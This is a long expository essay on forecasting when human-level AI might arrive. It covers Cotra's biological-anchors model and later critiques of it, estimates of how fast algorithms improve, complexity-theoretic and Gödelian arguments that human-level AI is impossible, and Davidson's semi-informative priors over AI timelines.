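She then raised this a thousandfold, because existing systems learned much less efficiently than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

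The most expensive anchor is the whole of evolution. Cotra assumed that the typical animal among our ancestors had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She put most of her effort and most of her weight on three anchors in between, which describe a neural network as large as a brain. For these she used the formula

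training FLOP = F × H × KPᵃ

F is the computation the model does in a subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's speed, to allow for engineers being less efficient than nature. P is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴ because existing networks had a fairly stable ratio of parameters to computation. KPᵃ is the number of training examples. She estimated K and a from theory and from experiments with existing networks. Her value for a was about 0.8, so a network with twice as many parameters needs about 74% more examples.

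H is the effective horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience the model must have before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but may take years when it runs a business. Cotra used three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. For the shortest range, her median compute estimate of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 3 × 10¹³ examples, since 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹.

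One of her calculations shows how hard H is to estimate. It assumes that some fraction of the training goes to skills that play out over a second, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80%, but 4.4 years, or about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. The fraction depends on how well short tasks prepare a model for long ones, which nobody had measured.

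The sixth anchor gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, but assumes that each training example takes years of experience. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. By the same reasoning, she calculated, training a model based on the mouse genome to learn new video games in an hour would have cost about $2 million, yet nobody had managed this despite several attempts.

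| Anchor | Median training cost in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra set the lifetime figure at 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because she ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to figures up to 10²⁷. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have spent the money and made a fortune. This argument is reasonable for 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $1 million. It is weaker for sums a thousand times larger, because companies may not pay for a result that nobody has shown to be possible. Investment in AI, for example, rose enormously after ChatGPT showed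 the public what language models could do.

The lowest and highest medians differ by 13 orders of magnitude. With the uncertainty around each median included, the estimates run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP, or 28 orders, according to a review of forecasting models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI. Cotra also weighted the anchors by her own judgement of how plausible they are. She gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, but said that someone could defend 25%.

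### From computation to dates

To get a date, Cotra had to predict when some project could afford the training. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors, and that after 2025 the most anyone will spend on one training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

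The report estimated a 10% chance that a project could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, a 47% chance by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100. The median was 2052. These figures made the report famous, and Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, repeated them for a larger audience.

We can get close to her median with a much simpler sum. Adding up the weights from the cheapest anchor, we pass 50% at the medium horizon, which needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020 a million dollars bought about 10²³ FLOP, so $100 billion would have bought 10²⁸. The gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude. If prices and algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, they close 0.24 orders a year between them, and

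6.5 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 27 years

This gives 2047 for a project willing to spend $100 billion. Cotra's model is far more careful, but this calculation shows which assumptions matter most. A tenfold error in the amount of computation required moves the date by about four years. Doubling the combined rate at which prices fall and algorithms improve brings it forward by more than 13 years.

Epoch AI's staff weighted five explicit models of AI timelines, giving Cotra's model half of the total weight and the model that counts insights only 3%. By 2022, Cotra's own median forecast had moved to 2040.

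### Must a machine use computation as a brain does?

Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thought the whole approach was wrong and that refining it could not help. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be absurd to conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because we know less about how they use it.

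He thought the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about making minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power has a graph. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once where a chip could do billions of steps one after another. He was confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind with less computation than a brain uses.

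The errors therefore don't cancel out. Researchers seldom forget how to do things, so the computation needed for the most efficient known route to human-level AI can only fall, and an estimate that assumes today's methods will tend to be too high. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought the rate of improvement she assumed was absurdly slow. He reckoned that at her rate, someone using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation.

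Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. Cotra had calculated when one expensive, brute-force route would become affordable. If that route works, someone will reach the goal by then, either that way or by a cheaper one. On this reading, the report puts a soft upper limit on the date rather than pinpointing it, so the fact that a cheaper route may turn up does not count against it. Karnofsky also answered the comparison with 20 watts. He said he would take an estimate based on electricity seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use grew and had begun to show the abilities of insects when it used as much power as an insect, because something like this had happened with computation.

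Yudkowsky's objection works well against Moravec and Kurzweil, who treated the brain's speed as the amount of computing power a machine would need. It is weaker against an upper limit, which still holds if engineers find a better method than the brain's. But Karnofsky's defence depends on the method that uses the most computing power actually working, and Yudkowsky doubted that too, suspecting that a larger version of GPT-3 would level off not far above GPT-3's ability. Developers have since gone far beyond that, mostly with larger networks of the same family, so the evidence now favours Karnofsky on this point. They have also changed the networks and added new kinds of training, as Yudkowsky expected in general, but he was no better than anyone else at predicting which techniques would succeed. He thought that mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each input, would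 probably lead nowhere, and many leading models now use it.

The upper limit is also less certain than it looks, because the evolution anchor counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Those animals also needed an environment, and simulating one rich enough to reward intelligence might take far more computation. Cotra noted that she was assuming researchers would have the data and environments they needed.

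A further difficulty with Karnofsky's reading is that Cotra herself said her probabilities were most reasonably taken as a rough central estimate. She thought some of her simplifications made the dates too late and others made them too early, and that these roughly balanced. The same calculation can't easily make 2052 both a cautious limit and a best guess. As a limit, it gave people who thought human-level AI was centuries away a good reason to reconsider, but Karnofsky agreed that it gave no such reason to people who already expected it sooner on other grounds.

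### How the forecast looked in 2026

Six years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviewed the forecasts, drawing on John Crox's 2025 comparison of them with actual outcomes, which used Epoch's data. Cotra had come close on the growth of spending and the fall in hardware prices, and so had largely foreseen the boom in data centres. She had left out the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller mistake. Her serious error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. On Epoch's figures they improved by about 200% a year, which means that the computation needed for a given result fell by about two-thirds each year.

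With the smaller errors included, Alexander says that Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model gave a median of 2043, which moved to 2030 when Crox put in Epoch's figures. The simpler sum above changes similarly. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year and nothing else changes, the 27 years shrink to 11, and the date moves from 2047 to 2031.

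Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly objected that most of her work had gone into estimating the computation required, and little into the trends used to convert that estimate into a date.

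Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, which had set a record for recognising images in 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44. It had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task, since later research found much slower progress on easy tasks than on hard ones. But Cotra also lowered the rate from 68% to about 30%, because she thought researchers would improve more slowly on a broad goal than on a benchmark they could aim at directly. In orders of magnitude, this adjustment accounts for nearly a third of the error.

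Alexander concludes that the framework was sound and that one bad parameter spoiled it. He points out that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon hardly changes the dates. He also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had earlier criticized the model for treating the main trends as single numbers. If Cotra had given each trend a range, the model would have given early dates a higher probability from the start.

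A critic on the forum LessWrong rejected this defence. The critic argued that multiplying a series of guesses works well when each is within a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel. But if nobody understands how a machine would come to think, an estimate can be wrong by any amount, and averaging several bad methods doesn't produce a good one. The critic compared the averaging to an economist's growth forecast that looks sensible only because a small chance of the Second Coming balances a small chance of a visit from helpful aliens. The critic also saw the evolution anchor as a warning sign, since most of it consists of computation by worms that had nothing to do with how people evolved.

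The critic also denied that progress had followed the path Cotra described. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the gain came from letting models work longer before answering, which Cotra's model didn't include. Alexander thinks this change is too small to count as a new paradigm. Other readers replied to the critic that longer answers soon become expensive, so this method can't replace many orders of magnitude of training computation.

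Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. Alexander is right that spending, prices and algorithms turned out to be measurable, and that correcting one rate brings the model close to many current forecasts, but this agreement doesn't show that the model is correct. Crox and Alexander could check how fast effective computation grew, but nobody can yet check how much is required, which was the subject of the anchors and most of Cotra's work. The critic has a good point about the averaging, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon figure is wrong.

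Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, provides some weak evidence about the lowest anchor, the human lifetime. Epoch estimated that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the same result would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of 2020, or roughly ten times the lifetime anchor's median. In that case the anchor was probably too low, because Grok 4 did not set off a new industrial revolution. At Cotra's rate of 30% a year, however, the equivalent would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below the median. So we can't say whether current models have passed even the lowest anchor without knowing how fast algorithms have improved.

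### How fast algorithms improve

The most cited estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch and elsewhere. In 2024, they compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency improved by about 180% a year (with an interval from about 80% to 430%).

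The table shows what the difference could mean for someone who thinks human-level AI needs ten more orders of magnitude of effective computation. It assumes that cheaper hardware and higher spending together increase computation fourfold each year, or by 0.6 orders of magnitude.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Orders of magnitude closed by algorithms per year | Years to close a gap of 10 orders |
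|---|---|---|
| 30% (Cotra's assumption) | 0.11 | 14 |
| 80% (slow end of the interval) | 0.26 | 12 |
| 200% (Alexander's figure) | 0.48 | 9 |
| 430% (fast end of the interval) | 0.72 | 8 |

Here the choice between 30% and 200% changes the wait by only about five years, because growth in hardware and spending accounts for much of the progress. If hardware and spending stopped growing, the wait would be 88 years at 30% and 21 years at 200%.

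Algorithms may not improve at a single rate. Ho's work implied that they had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period on small models, one at a time, and could account for a factor of less than 10. When they added published results for other innovations, the total was still less than 100. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation, so small models had improved much more slowly than large ones.

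This partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint about AlphaGo. If the advantage of new methods over old ones grows with computation, someone using old methods may need vastly more computation to match a large modern system, even if the two are close on a small task. The rate is also risky to extrapolate, because a few big changes produced most of the measured progress and there is no particular reason to expect the next one on schedule.

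Adding the rates, as the table does, also assumes that they are independent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that they are not, because spending on computation also pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Suppose that growth in hardware and spending falls by half, to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms keep improving by 200% a year, closing the ten orders takes 13 years instead of 9. If algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude, also halves, it takes nearly 19.

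## Arguments that the task is beyond any feasible machine

Anyone who divides the remaining distance by a rate of progress assumes that engineers can cover it, which some critics deny. A group of cognitive scientists say they have proved that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-level AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a mind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that no computer can match human mathematical insight. If any of these arguments is right, most of the forecasts are wrong whatever growth rates they use.

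### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but the time or memory needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to supply. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a decoy.

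They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but they think finding the right program is infeasible. They therefore claim to prove something close to Gil Kalai's suggestion that a program for passing the Turing test may exist but take exponential resources to find.

Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples that each pair a situation, s, with what a person did in it. She also has a number K, which limits the length of the program she may produce. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A no longer than K such that

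P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would pass as human in situation s. |B_s| ÷ |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would pass. The situation's description has length n, and the program must beat chance by a margin of ε(n).

The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations 100 bits long, the program would need to beat chance by only one part in 10,000. Dr. Ingenia's method can also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success stays within a similar limit. This makes the result look very strong, because a program that barely beats chance would be a very poor imitation of a person, and if she can't find even that, she can't find a good one.

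### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample consists of a string x of n bits and an answer y, which is a single bit. We know in advance that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of length at most k gives the right answer every time.
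- No program of length at most k does better than tossing a coin, except by a margin so small that it makes no practical difference.

Predicting an answer y from an input x can be difficult if, for example, each y is one bit of x encrypted with a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts every answer, but the answers look like coin tosses to anyone without it.

In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Roughly, this means a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved this.

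Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour. One of two possible behaviours is right, so chance is one half. She sets K equal to k, runs her method, and tests the resulting program on new samples. If a perfect program exists, her method will produce one that beats chance by the required margin if she runs it often enough. If none exists, no program within the length limit can do so. With a margin of one percentage point, 40,000 new samples would be plenty, because the typical error in the measured success rate would be about a quarter of a point. Her fast method would therefore solve a problem that supposedly has no fast solution.

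Therefore, if the usual beliefs about NP-hard problems are right, no fast method can learn to beat chance on every source of samples that some short, efficient program predicts perfectly. A report of a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, includes a similar qualification, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

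### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that this kind of general learning is intractable. He objects that van Rooij and colleagues explain a symbol as the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in their proof use it for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one of encrypted bits.

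Human behaviour is much more regular than encrypted bits. Photographs of natural scenes have structure at several scales, and chess players nearly always make legal moves. A method might learn these regularities well and still fail on encrypted bits, so we can't infer from that failure how well it could learn human behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some functions are easy to compute but can't be learned from examples.

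Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks computers can already do. The proof uses no fact about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet learned to classify in 2012, and conclude that this task is intractable too. To answer the possible objection that AlexNet did solve an intractable problem, he gives the example of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would also rule out this task, although a beginner could write a program for it in a few minutes.

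Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that these tasks are narrow, while human thought can deal with almost anything. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest say that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" but not across all domains. They repeat the theorem's conclusion and add that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning. They don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection, although the journal that published the theorem has since published his reply.

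Their wording became more cautious before publication. A draft said that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human behaviour in any reliable way, while the published version says that they cannot realistically do so in a reliable, domain-general way. The theorem doesn't establish this weaker claim either, because the proof doesn't address the range of subjects a system must handle. In Perfect-vs-Chance, every answer is a single bit. Showing that learning becomes intractable as the range of situations widens would require a different proof.

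### Hard in general and hard in one case

Computer scientists usually call a problem hard when no method solves all its cases quickly, but many of the cases may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values to variables can meet a list of conditions. SAT is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. But a computer can solve it quickly, even for a very long list, if each condition involves only two variables, so showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list.

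According to the theorem, every fast learning method fails on some source of samples, but that source may differ between methods. Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every fast method fails on one particular source, human behaviour. Legg's result about predictors has the same limitation, because a sequence that one predictor fails to predict may be easy for another.

Strictly speaking, a single finite task can't be NP-hard, because someone could write a program with all the answers built in. The term applies only to problems that come in unlimited sizes, and very little can be inferred from it about the number of steps needed at any particular size. For a problem of size n, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps and one that takes 1.01ⁿ steps both need exponential time, but when n is 1,000, the first takes about 10³⁰¹ steps and the second about 21,000. The theorem doesn't specify a size or a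 number of steps, so it can't support a comparison with the lifetime of the sun.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory says nothing practical about the limits of AI. That is too sweeping, since banks and governments rely on codes that seem hard to break in nearly every case. But cryptographers design those codes to hide every regularity. Nobody designed human behaviour that way, and much of it, including language, exists so that other people can understand it.

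### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he thinks someone could conceivably try to repair the proof. They would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. But a definition complete enough to generate such behaviour would already be close to the AI that the proof is meant to show nobody can find. A partial definition might be enough if it captured whatever makes the behaviour hard to learn.

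The algorithms people carry out might include behavior that no feasible machine could learn to predict. For example, a person can encrypt a message by adding secret random digits to it, a method called a one-time pad. No machine could learn to predict the result without knowing the digits, but neither could another person, so this failure would hardly count against the machine's intelligence. People usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and the task may become much easier to learn if the samples include their working. If people mostly carry out algorithms already published as code, the training data could include that code too.

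The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no method is better than another on average across all possible problems, but the right bias can help enormously on a particular problem. For example, AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image, and this bias suits photographs well. A proof that human-level AI is intractable to learn would have to show that no possible bias makes it tractable, including biases nobody has thought of.

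Guerzhoy admits that researchers may never find a suitable built-in design. Children are some evidence that one exists, since they learn a good deal of human behaviour from examples, with only as much built in as a genome and a cell can supply. This doesn't show that engineers can find an equivalent.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If producing them is an intractable problem, he says, either the standard belief about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt the belief than to accept the coincidence.

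This argument is weaker than his reply to the theorem. He leaves out the possibility that the general problem is intractable but evolution faced an easy case, although he used the same distinction between the general problem and particular cases against van Rooij. We can't easily dismiss this possibility as an unlikely coincidence because, as Shulman and Bostrom noted, observers exist only on planets where it happened.

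### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith don't rely on a theorem about learning. The philosopher and AI researcher William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in steps, which come down to these:

1. Engineers can build human-level AI only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software.
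2. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

In what they call a complex system, averages over time and space lose important information, and what happens next may depend on a long history rather than on the last step or two. They argue that statistical models can't be made to fit data from such systems.

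Rapaport replies that this shows at most a practical limit on present methods. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To prove impossibility, they would also have to show that nobody can invent another type, and they don't. They say there are three types of mathematical logic that a computer can handle, and Rapaport names three more as a small example of how easily they overlook alternatives. Researchers had worked on one of the three he names for about 40 years at the university where he and Smith both taught.

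He also notices that they come close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model predictively. This makes step 3 nearly true by definition for any complex system, so the question is whether human thinking meets the definition. But the textbook they cite for their account of complex systems says that such systems are algorithmic, and rejects the idea that nobody can ever understand them.

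Rapaport's other main objection is that they demand perfection. For example, they ask self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. He also points out that people's abilities vary, so engineers have no standard brain to copy, and a machine only has to come within the human range. It could do so by producing similar results in a different way, which he calls simulation, rather than by reproducing the brain's procedure in detail, which he calls emulation.

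### Whether a trained system needs such a model

Rapaport's distinction matters for systems that learn. Nobody who trains a language model writes down equations for the brain. A network trained on text is a mathematical model of a sort, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say.

Nobody can forecast rain for a particular afternoon three months from now, because small errors in the starting measurements grow too quickly. A computer can still generate three months of realistic weather, with plausible storms and dry spells. Similarly, people can hold a conversation without being able to predict each other's sentences, and a machine can give a sensible answer to a question without predicting the answer a particular person would have given.

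Landgrebe and Smith have a better objection to trained systems in particular. They say there is "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material" for conversation, presumably because people keep saying new things in new circumstances. In Guerzhoy's classification, this would be a claim about learnability, meaning that a network might be able to represent the skill but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that surprisingly many arguments against language models are claims of this kind. The objection is serious, but only tests can show how far a network's abilities extend beyond its training material.

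The evidence so far is against the strong version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim. They regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and they think machines can't achieve it because nobody can build a model that predicts the course of a conversation. Yet language models often passed for people in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, and by 2026 they could hold long conversations on almost any subject, using what someone had said many pages earlier. They did this although nobody had built the predictive model that Landgrebe and Smith thought necessary.

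Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that this is not mastery. Language models still state falsehoods confidently and misunderstand what people want, and a few minutes of chat are a weak test. But if systems can get this far without a predictive model of the mind, the lack of one doesn't show where they will stop. Landgrebe and Smith would need another reason to think the remaining faults are permanent.

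### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal proof rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". Because the rules are consistent, they can't prove it, and so it is true. Lucas and Penrose argue that a computer reasoning by fixed rules could never prove its own Gödel statement, whereas a person can see that it is true, and that human insight therefore exceeds that of any computer.

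The standard reply is that a person can see only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true. A computer can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the person has to know that the rules are consistent. If the rules are the ones the person reasons by, this is hard to know, because people contradict themselves fairly often, and even someone whose reasoning was consistent would have no sure way of knowing it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) notes that objections to this use of Gödel go back to Turing.

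Panigrahy and Sharan prove the narrower result that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at a human level only if it can solve every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

The main example is a program, Q, that takes two inputs, another program P and a record of the AI system's work on P. If the record validly shows the AI concluding that P always stops, Q runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise Q stops at once. If the AI is accurate, Q always stops, because it runs only programs that stop. But the AI can never conclude that Q always stops. If it did, Q could be run on itself and the record of that conclusion, and its output would have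 to differ from itself. A person who trusts the AI can therefore prove that Q always stops, even though the AI can't reach that conclusion.

This is a real limit, but it has little to do with whether machines can do what people do. It doesn't apply to systems that occasionally make mistakes, or to people. The definition of human-level reasoning is also so strict that a system fails it by leaving one problem unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow all three properties, and that they aren't trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI.

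Penrose proposes that thinking is a physical process that no ordinary computer can carry out. This could be true even if the argument from Gödel fails. Rapaport, in *Will AI Succeed?*, says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

### Whether any of this gives a lower bound

To be useful in an estimate, a lower bound would have to give the minimum amount of something, such as computation or labour, that human-level AI requires. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions give them "a reliable lower-bound on the real-world complexity" of the task. That would follow if her task were easier than the real one in every way, but they also replaced human behaviour with arbitrary samples, which may have made her task much harder. Guerzhoy concludes that the result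 is not a real bound. Even if it were, it would only describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and a forecaster couldn't turn that into a number of FLOP or years.

The arguments of Landgrebe and Smith and of Lucas and Penrose also don't show how much work human-level AI would take. They conclude that no amount of work on computers of the present kind would be enough, and if they are wrong, we learn nothing from them about how much is needed. A forecaster can use them only to assign a probability that such computers never reach human-level AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that one of these arguments is right, and a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 if none is. Their overall probability for 2050 falls to 47.5%, a smaller change than most disputes about growth rates would produce.

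Theory seems unlikely to produce a useful lower bound soon. Computer scientists haven't proved that SAT can't be solved in polynomial time, even though it is exactly defined and they have studied it for more than 50 years. Nobody has even defined human-level behaviour exactly. Lower bounds on description length can also be proved only up to a fixed limit. Guerzhoy expects that if a system with human-level language ever appears, it will do so before anyone proves such a system is possible.

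## Allowing for what nobody has thought of

Since theory supplies no minimum, forecasters have to rely on estimates that may leave out something important. A list of missing ideas can't include one that nobody has noticed is missing, and a calculation of computing power leaves out problems that more computing power won't solve. These omissions, often called unknown unknowns, can be shortcuts as well as obstacles. A forecaster can allow for them by looking at how long similar past projects took, surprises included. Forecasters call those projects a reference class, and an estimate based on them an outside view.

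### Treating each year as a trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made an estimate of this kind for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much research and computation went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked how likely this person should think it was that AGI would be built in later years. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

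In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds by adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the trials so far, then taking the share of successes in the total. By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

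That is too high, because the rule starts from absurd optimism. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. With trials of a month instead of a year, the second figure would have been 99%. Davidson therefore let the first-trial probability, f, take any value. If f is 1/300, for example, we imagine one success and 299 failures. After n real failures,

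chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

To get the chance of success within m years, we multiply together the chances of failing in each year and subtract the result from one. Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves

chance within m years = m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

With f at 1/300, the chance for the 16 years after 2020 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of failing for 64 years | Chance of success in the next 16 |
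|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.5% |

The formula gives little support to the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long without success. Sixty-four years of failure should hardly surprise someone who always expected the work to be hard, and at f = 1/300 they lower the annual chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1%, a person would have to have believed in 1956 that it would probably take more than a thousand years.

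The estimate also falls more slowly the more firmly the person held the original view. If we imagine ten successes and 990 failures, f still starts at 1/100, but 100 real failures lower it only to 1/110. If we imagine a tenth of a success and 9.9 failures, the same 100 real failures lower it from 1/100 to 1/1100. Davidson found both changes unreasonable and used between half and one imagined success.

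### Choosing the reference class

Nearly everything now depends on f. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific and technical fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he discounted it and assumed that a serious field has about a 25% chance of reaching such a goal within 100 years, which corresponds to f = 1/300. He also looked at famous conjectures, which mathematicians had settled at a rate of about one in 170 each year. Developments that transformed work and society have been so rare that he thought f should be below 1/130. He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, but called all these arguments fairly weak and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

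The method allows for unknown unknowns because the time researchers took in those 11 fields reflects both obstacles and shortcuts they had not foreseen. But this works only to the extent that those projects resemble AI. A reference class that included alchemy and other failures would give a lower f.

A forecaster can also assign some probability to AGI being impossible. If that probability was 20% in 1956, it should have risen to 23% by 2020, since decades without AGI are a little more likely if AGI is impossible. With f at 1/300, this adjustment lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

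### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers had put in and as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single system.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
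|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

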